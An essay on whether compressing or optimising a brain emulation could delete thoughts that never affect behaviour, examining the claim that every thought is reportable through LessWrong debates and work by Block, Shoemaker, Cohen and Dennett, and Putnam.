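# Thoughts that never affect behaviour, and what could be optimised away in an emulated brain

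## The claim, the dispute and the terms

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. People who write about the idea mostly ask whether an emulation would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. A narrower question is whether making the program more efficient could remove some of the person's thoughts. Programmers routinely rewrite software to run faster or use less memory while giving the same results, and whoever pays for an emulation's computers would have good reason to do the same to it. If some thoughts make no difference to anything the person says or does, such a rewrite could delete them without anyone noticing.

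Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, credit the worry to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written there. Dai's scenario starts with a population of emulations, all of which can truthfully say "I'm conscious". Someone compresses them into smaller and smaller programs with the same outputs, meaning everything an outside observer can record: speech, movement and, if the observer measures it, timing. At some stage the programs may produce the sentence "I'm conscious" for some reason other than being conscious, just as a one-line program can print it without anyone supposing that the program feels anything.

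A one-line program could not hold a conversation about anything besides consciousness, so an emulation compressed without changing any of the person's behaviour would still be far larger. But the scenario only requires the part that produces talk about consciousness to shrink. People have rather little to say about their own consciousness, so that part might be reduced to a small set of stored responses while the rest of the program stays large. Whether it could be reduced that far depends on how much of the person's other behaviour uses the same machinery.

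Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, supposed that two computers independently running the same AI program on the same inputs contribute twice as much conscious experience as one. He then asked about a second computer that only copies the first one's state after every operation. This computer goes through the same states in the same order without computing them. Compression raises the opposite difficulty because it keeps the outputs the same but changes the states that lead to them.

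### How the dispute developed

In February 2014 a commenter retold Dai's scenario in a LessWrong thread for miscellaneous discussion and added that turning a brain into a program already compresses it. Anyone who doubts the last program in Dai's series therefore has some reason to doubt the first.

A second commenter objected. Suppose the compression loses nothing, so that the small program gives the same output as the large one for every input. If only the large program is conscious, then consciousness has no effect on behaviour, and evolution could never have selected for it. A third commenter pointed out that this does not follow, because consciousness may cause the behaviour in one system while something else causes the same behaviour in the other. The objector accepted the logic but thought an unconscious mechanism with a person's full range of behaviour was about as likely as a car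 that reaches Los Angeles with every turn and stop set in advance. He added that evolution favours economical mechanisms, so consciousness is probably the economical way to produce the behaviour. That last step is weak because, as the first commenter replied, a programmer may make a quite different trade-off between speed and size than evolution did.

The two then argued about which outputs count. A person with ten seconds left to live will probably say nothing in that time that bears on consciousness, but the first commenter held that this doesn't justify compressing the consciousness away. The objector answered that the potential outputs are the ones that matter, so an emulation of the dying person must still be able to write what the person would have written given longer. If years of expert schooling would let the person say more about consciousness, the emulation needs that capacity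 too.

The scenario returned in 2017 in a LessWrong post, *Steelmanning the Chinese Room Argument*, which its author traced to an old conversation with Dai. To steelman an argument is to put it in its strongest form. In John Searle's 1980 argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, Searle understands no Chinese but sits in a room and follows a program for answering Chinese characters that come under the door. The people outside wrongly suppose that a Chinese speaker is inside. The 2017 version replaces the room with a sealed box running a program that engineers made by scanning a human brain. They then optimised the program to use less processing power and memory while keeping the same input-output behaviour. The box says that it is conscious and that it experiences red. The author was not sure whether to trust that it has the experiences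 of the original brain, partly because of a comparison with a person who has resolved never to reveal a secret.

The fullest exchange came in 2024, in the comments under Rob Bensinger's essay *When Is a Mind Me?*, which deals with personal identity and uploading (the forum's usual word for making an emulation). One commenter described how the optimising might happen without anyone deciding to do it. A computer could monitor a fragment of the emulated neural network, train a smaller fragment to have the same input-output behaviour, and swap it in while the emulation runs. It could also skip any branch of the program that makes no difference to behaviour at that moment, as ordinary compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions) already do. The company running the emulation might never mention these changes, since its customers would behave just as before and a tenfold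 gain in speed is worth money. The commenter's main complaint was that nobody has a principled way to tell which of these changes might be harmful.

Another commenter proposed that whatever acts like a person in all possible situations has that person's experiences. The first commenter found this test odd, because it makes whether the emulation feels something now depend on many situations, most of which never occur. In his example, nobody ever asks the emulation about a certain childhood experience, and the uploading machine has this information in advance, so it can cut whatever the person will never use. A thought with no influence on behaviour "can get optimized away", and one that influences behaviour by only a few bits can be replaced by a different thought with the same effect.

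The reply, the reportability claim, was that no such thoughts exist, because a person can always be asked to say aloud what they are thinking. On this view, every thought could in principle influence output, so it is impossible to swap a thought for its few bits of effect. Another LessWrong commenter, green leaf, has defended a general form of the claim, arguing that a thought need not actually be communicated and that "the important part is that you are capable of communicating it". According to green leaf, this capacity alone changes the person's pattern of inputs and outputs, because otherwise the person could not communicate the thought even in principle.

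### What an emulation copies

According to another comment in the 2024 discussion, a person is the algorithm, not the implementation, and would therefore remain the same algorithm even if engineers turned them into a giant lookup table (a stored list of answers). In the ordinary vocabulary of computing, this is a mistake because it confuses two of three things that a rewrite can change separately.

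Sorting a list of numbers shows the difference between a function, an algorithm and an implementation. The function is the pairing of each input list with its output, such as [3, 1, 4, 2] with [1, 2, 3, 4]. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted, so the sorted list grows from [3] to [1, 3] to [1, 3, 4] to [1, 2, 3, 4]. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half to get [1, 3] and [2, 4], and then merges the two. An implementation is a particular way of carrying out an algorithm, such as insertion sort written in a particular programming language or done by a person with numbered cards.

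Insertion sort and merge sort compute the same function, but the partial list 1, 3, 4 occurs only in insertion sort and the partial list 2, 4 only in merge sort. For a list of 1,000 numbers, insertion sort can need up to 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort always needs fewer than 9,000. A programmer who cares only about the sorted list will switch to merge sort, and insertion sort's intermediate steps will disappear. A lookup table would remove even more, since it computes the same function with hardly any intermediate steps.

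Proponents imagine an emulation that copies much more than a function. The LessWrong post *consciousness of simulations and uploads* describes the extreme case, in which a computer simulates the brain of a woman called Simone atom by atom. It also simulates the signals into and out of the regions for sight, hearing and language, so experimenters can ask her questions and get answers. A working emulation would probably be coarser, treating each neuron as a unit and only approximating its response to its inputs. Its makers would still reproduce the parts and their connections, as one would when copying a car. The objector of 2014 used this comparison to explain why nobody would build an emulation from a record of behaviour. Because people have memory, a complete record of what a person would do under every input would have to cover every possible lifetime, and it would be vastly bigger than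 the brain.

Copying the parts preserves functional organisation. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* describes the view that a system made of any material can be conscious if its parts interact, respond to inputs and produce outputs in the right causal pattern. Mogensen thinks the main argument for this view is weaker than its reputation. How far the view supports consciousness in a copy depends on what counts as a part. One commenter on *consciousness of simulations and uploads* accepted that there is a good argument for attributing human consciousness to a fine-grained functional duplicate of a human, but saw no reason to extend it to a coarse-grained one. Replacing a thousand simulated neurons with a smaller network can preserve the coarse-grained organisation while destroying the fine-grained organisation.

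Computational functionalism, the theory most favourable to emulation, leaves the same gap. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* collects several statements of the theory. The shortest, from Gualtiero Piccinini, is that "the mind is the software of the brain", where "software" could mean the function or the algorithm. Hilary Putnam's more exact version identifies particular mental states with particular states of a machine. Under Putnam's version, a rewrite that keeps the outputs but discards those states is not guaranteed to preserve the mind.

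### Three ways a thought can matter

The two sides in 2024 were partly addressing different questions. The person in the example could report the childhood experience if anyone asked, but the machine still removes the memory from the program because nobody is going to ask.

A thought's influence can be defined by comparing two states of an emulation that are identical except that only one includes the thought. The thought has actual influence if the two states lead to different outputs given the inputs the emulation actually receives during the rest of its life. It has potential influence if they would lead to different outputs under at least one possible sequence of inputs, whether or not the emulation ever receives that sequence. It has only internal influence if the two states lead to different later states inside the program but to the same outputs under every possible sequence of inputs.

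If a woman thinks "I left the oven on" and turns back, her thought has actual influence. If she remembers a tune from school on the train, tells nobody and does nothing differently, the memory has only potential influence, because she might have mentioned it if a companion had asked what was on her mind. Any human example of a thought with internal influence only would assume the point in dispute, but software provides clear examples. A sorting program might keep a running tally of its comparisons and never print it. Each value of the tally determines the next, but the tally cannot affect the sorted result, whatever list the program is given. A compiler may remove it. If timing counts as output, however, the tally does affect the output, because adding to it takes time.

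Defenders of the reportability claim mean it as a claim about potential influence. They hold that for every thought there is some input, typically a question, that would make it affect behaviour. This implies that no thought has internal influence only, so a single example of such a thought would refute the claim. A claim about actual influence would be very hard to believe, since people have many passing thoughts that they neither mention nor act on, and neither commenter in 2024 defended it.

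"Can always be asked" also doesn't specify when the question is asked. Someone asked today about a stray thought from last Tuesday may be unable to report it because it left no memory. The thought still had potential influence if a question on Tuesday would have elicited it. So the claim can be true of every thought when it occurs, even if most thoughts become unreportable soon afterwards.

How far the reportability claim protects an emulation depends on which inputs must produce the same outputs after a rewrite. If the programmers need to match only the life the emulation will actually lead, the claim does not rule out deleting thoughts that could influence behaviour but never do. If they have to match the answers to every question anyone could ask, and the claim is true, then deleting a thought without replacing it will change some answer. They may still be able to replace it with something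 else that produces the same answers. In insertion sort, the partial list 1, 3, 4 influences the output, since a fault in it would spoil the result, but merge sort produces the same output without that list. Similarly, a thought can affect what a person would say without being the only thing that could have that effect.

### Contents, experiences and two senses of "conscious"

"Thought" has so far covered both contents that a sentence can express, such as "I left the oven on", and experiences, such as a pain. A person can convey the content more or less completely by saying the sentence. They can also report that they are in pain, where it hurts and roughly how much, but it is much less clear that this is everything there was to the pain.

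In the 1990s, the philosopher Ned Block introduced two terms that fit this difference fairly well. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of a state's content for reasoning, report and the control of action. The reportability claim is close to true by definition for access-conscious thoughts, because being available for report is part of what the term means. It remains open whether some thoughts lack access altogether, and whether we can experience more than we can access.

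Availability is also a looser condition than it sounds. green leaf gives the example of a viewer with good eyesight who consciously perceives all 100 pixels of a grid at once, but identifies an individual pixel only by turning attention to it. green leaf doesn't consider this a counterexample, because whatever affects perception is by definition within consciousness and the viewer could go through the pixels one by one. A sceptic will ask whether attention to a pixel reveals an existing experience or produces a new one, and the viewer would give the same report either way.

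The claim may therefore hold for contents but fail for experiences. Perhaps every pain is reportable, in that the sufferer would say something hurts if asked. In reply to a critic, the 2017 post's author described two people who scream alike at the press of a button, although only one of them suffers. Similarly, a single emulation might produce the same scream with or without the suffering. If a pain contributes only a scream, a wince and a few words about where it hurts, a programmer could replace it with any state that produces the same output with less computation.

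## Arguments that every thought can be reported

The commenter who claimed in 2024 that every thought can be reported argued that someone can always ask about it. Philosophers have defended similar conclusions by arguing that nobody could know about or discuss a mental state with no effects, and that no experiment could test for an experience that whoever has it cannot report.

### The argument from asking

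Written out in full, the reason given in 2024 runs as follows:

1. While a person is having a thought, someone could ask what they are thinking.
2. The person's answer would be different if they were not having that thought.
3. Therefore every thought has potential influence, because a possible question would bring out the difference.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, that the answer would differ. This is plainly true of most thoughts that come to mind, since someone planning dinner will say so if asked. But anyone who believes in unreportable thoughts already denies that the answer would differ for those thoughts, so the argument gives them no reason to change their mind. More examples don't help much, because any thought a person can offer as an example is one they have just reported. Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, describes the same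 difficulty in laboratory research. Researchers identify conscious states by evidence such as verbal reports and deliberate actions, which is equally evidence that the person has access to those states. Their confirmed cases will therefore all be accessible ones, whether or not inaccessible ones exist.

Asking someone about a mental state might also change that state. *Susan Blackmore's illusionism* (2022) reports that Blackmore, a psychologist, compares trying to find out whether we are conscious when we aren't introspecting to opening the refrigerator to see if the light is on when the door is closed. Perhaps the brain builds a unified model of self, attention and perceptions only when a person introspects. The rest of the time, its processes would run in parallel, with no division into conscious and unconscious ones.

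How much this damages the argument depends on how the question changes the emulation's state. Two copies of an emulation might be identical except that one has a tune in its head, and both might be asked the same question. The question may stop the tune, but if that copy retains enough to say "a tune", the answers differ and the thought had potential influence. The argument is harder to defend when the question puts both copies into the same state. If only one copy feels its left foot and both are asked "Can you feel your left foot?", both will now feel it and say yes. A follow-up question about what they felt a moment ago might distinguish them, but both might also guess and give the same answer.

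If nothing in the brain is definitely conscious until the person introspects, as Blackmore suggests, then no conscious thought was hidden there beforehand. Her suggestion therefore doesn't provide an example of an unreportable conscious thought, but it does undermine the assumption that there is always a definite answer to what someone was thinking before anyone asked.

People's answers also depend on more than the state in question. Sandberg and Overgaard (2025) recount in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’* that Fahrenfort and colleagues found unpleasant sounds and loss of money change the criteria by which people rate how clearly they perceived something. Someone with a faint impression might therefore report it under one set of penalties but not under another. This slightly supports the reportability claim, which needs only one possible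 input that would reveal the difference, because the penalties can be part of the input. It also makes the claim harder to check by asking once.

The words "in principle" need limits too. In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, Cohen and Dennett (2011) imagine a patient who is fully conscious but completely paralysed, including the eyes. The patient can still attend to what people say and remember parts of it, but cannot answer questions. Taken literally, the claim that every thought can be reported is false of this patient, whose thoughts have only internal effects. A programmer who had to match only the outputs of an emulation in this condition could use a program that did nothing.

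The claim that every thought can be reported becomes trivial if it allows any new output channel. A defender can reply that the paralysed patient could report the thoughts through such a channel, but a programmer could also connect a display to the sorting program's running tally, and even the tally would then affect the output. It is better to specify the channels in advance, for instance as the speech and movement of a healthy person, and to require that an emulation have them in working order. The claim then covers the patient's thoughts only in the sense that a person with the same thoughts and a working body could report them.

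The claim concerns each thought singly, so it can hold even if many images pass through someone's mind while they are still describing one of them. Allowing unlimited time causes a different problem. If an output at any later time will do, almost any difference inside a brain might count, since a small difference could grow until it changed the timing of a blink years later. The thought would have potential influence, but nobody could learn from the blink what the thought had been, which falls well short of reporting it. The thought could also be replaced by any other that changed the timing of the blink in the same way.

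### The argument from self-knowledge

In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined creature physically identical to a human being but without consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, argues against the idea by pointing out that a zombie would do everything its conscious twin does, including writing philosophy papers about consciousness. If removing consciousness leaves the papers unchanged, then consciousness is not why anyone writes them, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they were true. Yudkowsky concludes that whatever we mean by "consciousness" must be among the causes of our talking about it.

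The general form of the argument is:

1. People know about some of their own mental states and talk about them.
2. A person can know or talk about a state only if it helps to cause their beliefs about it.
3. A state with no effects causes no beliefs.
4. Therefore no mental state that people know or talk about is without effects.

Shoemaker's *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975) gives a careful version of this argument to defend functionalism, the theory that a state counts as pain, for example, because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor had objected that a state might have all the causal relations of pain and yet feel like nothing. This became known as the "absent qualia" objection, because philosophers call the way an experience feels its qualia, or qualitative character.

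Shoemaker answered that pain tends to cause "qualitative beliefs", or beliefs that one feels a certain way, as well as wincing and the belief that something is wrong with one's body. A state with the same causal relations as pain would cause these beliefs too. Someone in that state would be convinced that they felt pain, and everything they said, did or found by introspection would support that conviction. A brain scan showing an unusual physical state wouldn't refute it, because we have no better evidence that our own physical states come with feelings. So if absent qualia were possible, none of us could know that we weren't in the same position. Shoemaker found it absurd to suppose that when ordinary people talk about how they feel, they mean something nobody could know.

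He denied that this was verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has meaning only if someone could verify it. He assumed that people can know the felt quality of pain in at least some of the ways they know about pain, and that nobody can know about a feature with no effects. Some people reject the second assumption. *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (Jackson, 1982) argues that people resist qualia mainly because they believe qualia would need a causal role in the brain, and that qualia need no such role. A supporter of this view can say that a single brain event causes both the experience and the report, so the report is still evidence of the experience, much as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm. But we trust barometers because we have also observed storms directly. If experiences have no effects, none of our beliefs about them come from observing them, including the belief that they accompany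 certain brain events.

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, rejected a different step in the argument, the inference that if absent qualia are possible, then the feeling of our own pains makes no difference to what those pains do. He accepted that people know how their pains feel and was willing to accept that knowledge needs a causal connection.

Block's example is a body that looks like yours but has a small man working inside its head. The man keeps the number of the current state on a blackboard. When a pattern of input lights comes on, he looks up that state and input in an enormous table on the wall, writes the new state number on the blackboard, and presses the output buttons that the table specifies. Because the table describes you, the body behaves as you would, whatever sequence of inputs it receives. It asks for aspirin whenever you would, though the man may feel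 well. Block didn't think the example should convince anyone that the body has no pain. He argued that even if it had only "ersatz pain", a state with the causal relations of pain but no feeling, your own pain might still depend on its feeling for all its effects.

Block compared this with a hydraulic computer. An electronic machine could have the same functional organisation without containing any fluid, but it would not follow that the fluid in the hydraulic machine does nothing. Similarly, the existence of mousetraps without springs does not show that springs do nothing in the traps that have them. Block contrasted these cases with the colour of the wires inside a computer that nobody can open. The colour makes no difference to how the machine works, so nobody outside could find out what it is. He accused Shoemaker of assuming that anyone who believes in absent qualia must think of qualia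 as like the wire colours, when qualia could equally well be like the fluid.

Block attributed the mistake to an ambiguity. The claim that a feeling makes no difference to the causal role of pain can mean that your pain could lose its feeling and still have the same effects, or only that some other system could have a state with those effects and no feeling. If the first were true, you could never know about the feeling, but the second doesn't imply this. If it did, the same reasoning would imply that an engineer could never know that a hydraulic computer contains fluid, because an electronic one could do its job.

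I think Block wins this exchange, but the disagreement does not end there.

 

Shoemaker, replying to Block in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, wrote that functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind if a state without qualitative character can be functionally equivalent to pain. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, described the division as one between functionalists, who identify consciousness with a role, and physicalists, who identify it with whatever implements that role. Dennett, in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, sided with the functionalists, arguing that the availability of information across the brain is consciousness, not a cause of it. On Dennett's view, a rewrite that keeps the role keeps the consciousness. If consciousness is more like Block's fluid, a rewrite could remove it from a system in which it had real effects.

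The same disagreement came up in a 2013 LessWrong thread about emulations. One participant was almost certain that a copy would be conscious if its simulated synapses behaved like biological ones and the person reported no difference. He expected any interference with consciousness to show up in what the copy wrote about it. Someone objected that people with brain damage sometimes can't recognise their own deficits. The first participant agreed, but still expected the copy's philosophy papers on consciousness to get much worse. Another participant argued that if the implementation of the synapses could matter to consciousness while the brain's large-scale behaviour stayed the same, consciousness would play no part in what we say about it. The reply was that a dialysis machine works without nephrons, the kidney's filtering units, and nobody takes this to show that nephrons do nothing in kidneys.

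Dialysis is a close parallel to optimisation, because the machine takes over a job that the patient's organ used to do. The thread also qualifies Yudkowsky's argument, which is persuasive when nobody has arranged for the system to talk about consciousness. A faithful copy of the synapses meets this condition, since its makers copied only small parts and the talk emerged by itself. The condition fails for a system built to reproduce the talk, such as one made by an optimiser that compares smaller programs with the original person's outputs and keeps the ones that match. Such an optimiser selects for talk about consciousness, including philosophy papers, regardless of what produces it.

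Even where the argument from self-knowledge works, it rules out only states with no effects at all. Shoemaker's unknowable feature makes no difference to a state's tendency to cause other states. A thought that altered later thoughts but could never alter speech or movement would not fit that description, and neither does the sorting program's tally. The argument also concerns kinds of state more than individual instances. People can talk about pains because some pains cause reports, but it doesn't follow that every pain could cause one.

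### The argument from testability

Cohen and Dennett's paper deals with the states that Shoemaker's argument leaves alone, those with effects inside the brain that the person has no way to report. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A scientific theory of consciousness must make claims that evidence could confirm or refute.
2. Evidence that a person is conscious of something comes from the products of functions such as attention, memory and language, for instance a spoken report or the press of a button.
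3. An experience with no connection to any of these functions would produce no such evidence.
4. Therefore a theory that includes such experiences is not scientific.

One theory they argue against, proposed by Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, is that visual experience arises from recurrent processing, in which visual areas of the brain keep sending signals back and forth. On this theory, the experience doesn't depend on whether the activity spreads to the frontal areas involved in reporting it.

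Cohen and Dennett describe a "perfect experiment", which they admit is profoundly unrealistic, to show what is wrong with theories of this type. Surgeons isolate the parts of a patient's visual cortex that represent colour. These areas still respond normally to what the patient looks at, but can no longer send signals to higher areas. The areas for shape, motion and brightness keep all their connections. When the patient looks at a red apple, the colour areas respond as they did before the operation. The patient recognises the apple but denies seeing any colour, even when told about the activity in the colour areas. If that shade of red used to make the patient tense, it no longer does, because an emotional reaction would mean that the colour signal had reached the rest of the brain.

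A theory that places colour experience in the isolated areas implies that the patient experiences red despite denying it. The denial can't count as evidence against the theory, because the theory predicts it. Cohen and Dennett ask what evidence could count against the theory if the denial doesn't.

Cohen and Dennett also consider whether the isolated areas might have an experience of their own. Connecting these areas to a loudspeaker alone would produce no report, because nothing in them can select a thought and decide how to describe it. A more sophisticated device with these abilities probably would report colour. They say the device would then have made the colour information conscious by giving it access to the necessary functions, and would not have revealed an experience that was already there. Their opponents can say the device allowed an existing experience to be reported, and the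 report would be identical in either case.

The perfect experiment describes brain activity that could not affect behaviour, because activity in the isolated areas has only internal influence. Cohen and Dennett claim that nobody has grounds for calling this activity conscious. That supports the reportability claim only if "thought" means a conscious thought, and only as far as untestability is a reason for disbelief. An untestable hypothesis can still be true. If a company proposed to delete the isolated areas from an emulation to save money, the customer would want to know whether this would end an experience, and being told that no experiment could tell would not answer the question.

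In a passage that Cohen and Dennett quote, Lamme concedes that nobody can know whether they are having a conscious experience without using functions such as attention, memory or inner speech. But he thinks this limits self-knowledge and would rather not let it define consciousness. *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness* (2020) explains his position that researchers should use neuroscience to decide what consciousness is, and then look for recurrent processing. The obvious method would be to find out what happens in the brain when people are undoubtedly conscious of something, then check whether the same thing happens when they can't report it.

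Phillips describes the difficulty. In the undoubted cases of consciousness, the machinery for report is also available, so we can't tell from them whether that machinery is part of what makes the state conscious. Experiments on whether people experience more than they can report have the same problem. The dispute continued in 2012 with *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology*, a reply from Lamme's side, and Cohen and Dennett's *Response to Fahrenfort and Lamme*. Someone can find recurrent processing important without taking Lamme's side. Pitts, Lutsyshyna and Hillyard point out that some of the main advocates of recurrent processing theory believe in experience without any attentional selection, but that the core of the theory doesn't require it.

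Phillips objects that Cohen and Dennett's argument shows, at best, that consciousness without any function is unscientific. This is a much weaker claim than the hypothesis that consciousness requires cognitive access, which says that a state is conscious only if its content is directly available, without further processing, for tasks such as reporting and reasoning. A state might fail this test and still have a function. Suppose the red apple did make the patient tense, although the patient could say nothing about its colour. Cohen and Dennett count emotional reactions among the functions that could provide evidence of consciousness, but becoming tense is not reporting or reasoning. A state's content might also become available only after further processing. Either state could affect output, so the argument leaves room for experiences that do so even though the person cannot directly report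 them.

A recent proposal comes closer to making reportability part of the definition of consciousness. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) argue that phenomenal and access consciousness are two necessary conditions for consciousness rather than two types of it. To be conscious, information must have a format that could give it a distinctive feel, and other systems in the brain must have access to it. Information that has the right format but cannot influence behaviour remains unconscious. On this view, the activity in the isolated colour areas is unconscious, and no conscious thought can have only internal influence.

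Their main reason is that experiments have supported theories that emphasise sensory processing as well as theories that emphasise access, which would make sense if each kind of theory had identified one of the requirements. This is a reasonable basis for a research programme, but it gives Lamme no independent evidence that the isolated areas feel nothing. The access requirement is also somewhat unclear. In one place Mudrik and colleagues require at least a minimal influence on cognition or behaviour, which a thought that affected only later thoughts might have.

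Their proposal gives an emulation less protection than it seems to. They say that an AI system could have access to its internal states without being conscious, because access is only one of the two conditions. A rewrite could therefore preserve every report while changing the format that made the original states feel like something. Cohen and Dennett's view doesn't guarantee safety either. They hold that consciousness depends on functions such as attention and memory acting on the information, and that behaviour is only the usual sign of this, as the paralysed patient illustrates. The patient in the perfect experiment says that the colour has gone, but an emulation would still call the apple red after an optimiser had replaced those functions with something that needed less computation, because the optimiser was designed to preserve that answer.

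## Imagined cases of thoughts that never show

LessWrong commenters and philosophers have imagined several cases that might refute the reportability claim. Most of these cases describe someone who doesn't express a thought, which is much easier to imagine than someone who wouldn't express it under any circumstances.

### Thoughts that nobody happens to ask about

In the 2014 thread's example, a person with ten seconds left to live may say nothing about consciousness in that time, but could if someone asked right away. Ten seconds is enough to say about 25 words at an ordinary speaking rate, which would cover most passing thoughts. With half a second left, the person could report almost nothing, and many different states of mind would lead to the same output.

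The best reply is the one the objector gave at the time, that what matters is what the person would say if they had longer. This requirement is clear for an emulation, because someone sets its deadline by deciding to stop a program that could have kept running. It is less clear for someone whose brain is about to fail, since giving them another minute also means changing the state of their brain. But if the person still has time to report a thought, the deadline removes only the thought's actual influence on behaviour.

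The emulation that nobody asks about a childhood experience could also describe it if asked. If the memory never comes to mind, deleting it removes its ability to answer but no thoughts. If the emulation sometimes recalls the experience silently, deleting the memory removes those thoughts too. The commenter who proposed this case in 2024 added that the people running the emulation could choose its circumstances, such as a short life in which nobody asks it much. The commenter also imagined a bug that changes the emulation's response to one situation it never encounters.

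The defender of the reportability claim answered that an emulation with this bug would be, to a very slight extent, a different person with slightly different experiences. For example, a version of you who would choose vanilla ice cream over chocolate in one specific situation would probably have slightly different preferences in general, and so would feel slightly different even if the situation never arose. This is reasonable for people, whose choices come from preferences that affect much else. But a programmer could add an instruction that does nothing until one exact sentence arrives, and the rest of the program would run as before. The memory that nobody asks about could still affect behaviour, so this case doesn't refute the reportability claim.

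In 2014 the first commenter also said that he would still be conscious if he were mute, or if his religion forbade him to talk about being conscious. A mute person can still write or nod, so he lacks only one form of output. The religious person could speak but has a reason not to. The commenter's harder question was how anyone could know that a list of inputs and outputs is long enough, given that speech alone is not enough. The objector replied that he meant every possible input, over every possible lifetime. That settles which inputs to include, but someone still has to choose which outputs count.

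### People who hide every sign of pain

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) imagined two communities to refute logical behaviourism, the doctrine that statements about minds are really statements about actual or potential behaviour. He also attacked the weaker doctrine that a statement about someone's mind implies, by its meaning, something about their behaviour.

Members of the first community, the super-spartans, have trained themselves for ideological reasons never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain. They occasionally mention the pain, in a pleasant voice, and admit that hiding it takes great effort, so it still affects what they say. The super-super-spartans have given up even talking about pain, and pretend not to know what the word refers to. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and then that screaming would disgrace his family.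 Putnam concluded that "X has a pain" by itself implies nothing about X's behaviour, not even about what X would normally or probably do.

Stout, in *Behaviourism*, replies that these people have a reason to hide their pain and would express it if that reason went away. In Putnam's own story, outsiders convert one adult super-spartan to their way of thinking, and he begins to show pain normally, while reporting that his pains are no more intense than before. Putnam thought it absurd that we should be entitled to say the whole species feels pain only because this one convert happened to live. But the reportability claim requires only that some possible argument or experience would have converted him, whether or not he ever lived. The super-super-spartan who fears that he will scream in a minute also seems to think that his self-control has a limit.

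Behaviourists can make an even weaker claim. According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, most have claimed only that a given state of mind makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. Moaning is one such difference, and a spartan suppressing pain might show others, such as doing sums more slowly or forgetting more of a conversation.

Stout is more doubtful about someone who would show no pain under any circumstances. He thinks it makes no sense to call this person's pain unbearable, because an unbearable pain is one that the sufferer cannot bear stoically. He suggests that it may then make no sense to call it pain, since pain is a state that is unbearable in its extreme forms. His point about the word "unbearable" is fair, but the further step is weak, because how bad a pain feels and whether it makes someone scream could be separate facts, as Putnam argues.

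Putnam compared pain with a disease. "Multiple sclerosis" means whatever normally causes certain symptoms, so the disease could turn out to have quite different symptoms at lower temperatures. This is a good argument against defining pain as a set of responses, since a cause is not made up of its effects. But a disease that causes no symptoms in the cold would still cause its usual ones in the warm, so the comparison supports the idea that a pain with no effect on behaviour could have one under other conditions.

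Functionalists can accept pain that would never show at all, since their theory defines pain partly by its effects on other mental states. *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, by Koons and Pruss, sets out versions of the theory in which a typical claim is that if a system were in internal state S and received input I, it would move to another internal state and produce a certain output. Two states can therefore lead to different internal states while always leading to the same outputs. A super-super-spartan's pain would still count as pain because it causes thoughts about disgrace. But a functionalist who answers Putnam this way gives up the reportability claim, since that pain would affect only other internal states.

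Putnam expected the objection that nobody could test whether the super-super-spartans feel pain. Finding the electrical pattern that accompanies pain in ordinary people wouldn't settle the question, because what holds for ordinary people may not hold for them. So he imagined "V-waves" from the brain, which a fairly simple scheme decodes into a person's unspoken thoughts in coherent English. If the scheme worked on ordinary people and also produced complaints of pain from the super-super-spartans, nobody could attribute that to chance. Further evidence might still overturn the conclusion that they feel pain. For example, a second kind of wave, found only in super-super-spartans, might decode into gloating about how well the V-waves had fooled everyone.

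There can therefore be evidence for a thought that the thinker's behaviour conceals, which weakens the argument from testability. Counting V-waves as output because instruments can record them would be like connecting a display to the sorting program's tally. Reading an emulation's V-waves would mean reading the program's memory, which an optimisation may change as long as it preserves behaviour. Someone who compared the memory before and after the optimisation might find that the complaints had disappeared even though the conversation was the same.

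### The secret-keeper

*Steelmanning the Chinese Room Argument* describes a person in a room who communicates through a terminal. He knows a secret, for example that the Moon landings were a hoax, and is absolutely committed to never revealing it in any way. According to the paper, someone observing his inputs and outputs couldn't, in general, distinguish him from a person who doesn't know the secret. But the reportability claim covers every conversation that could take place, not just the one the observer sees.

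The man's resolve is itself a disposition, and people usually have reasons for their resolutions. If he made a promise, he might reveal the secret after receiving a real or convincingly forged message releasing him from it. He might also talk if he came to believe the secret was already public. If the inputs include what happens to his body, torture might make him talk. A man with the same resolve and no secret would respond differently to at least some of these inputs. He might invent a confession under torture, but it would match the first man's secret only by luck.

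A drug is less clearly an input than a message is, because it changes how the brain works instead of giving the brain something to respond to. The equivalent for an emulation might be editing the program. Counting edits as inputs would make the reportability claim trivial, just as allowing any new output channel would. A rewrite also couldn't be required to respond to the same edits, since an instruction to connect a particular memory to the voice has no meaning in a program that doesn't store that memory. A drug should count as an input only if the emulation's makers gave it its own channel, which the original and the rewrite could both have.

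The defender needs only one input that works, and the number of different 1,000-character messages, using 26 letters and a space, has more than 1,400 digits. It is hard to believe that a human secret-keeper would type exactly the same replies to all of these messages, and in every longer conversation, as they would without the secret.

But the post stipulates that the commitment is absolute. If this means that he would respond to every possible input exactly as he would without the secret, then the secret has only an internal influence, and the reportability claim is false in this case. A defender of the claim might answer, with green leaf, that the man can still communicate the secret, since he has the memory and the words and would type it if he decided to. But no input would lead him to decide that, so this ability does not make the difference to his inputs and outputs that green leaf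 expected.

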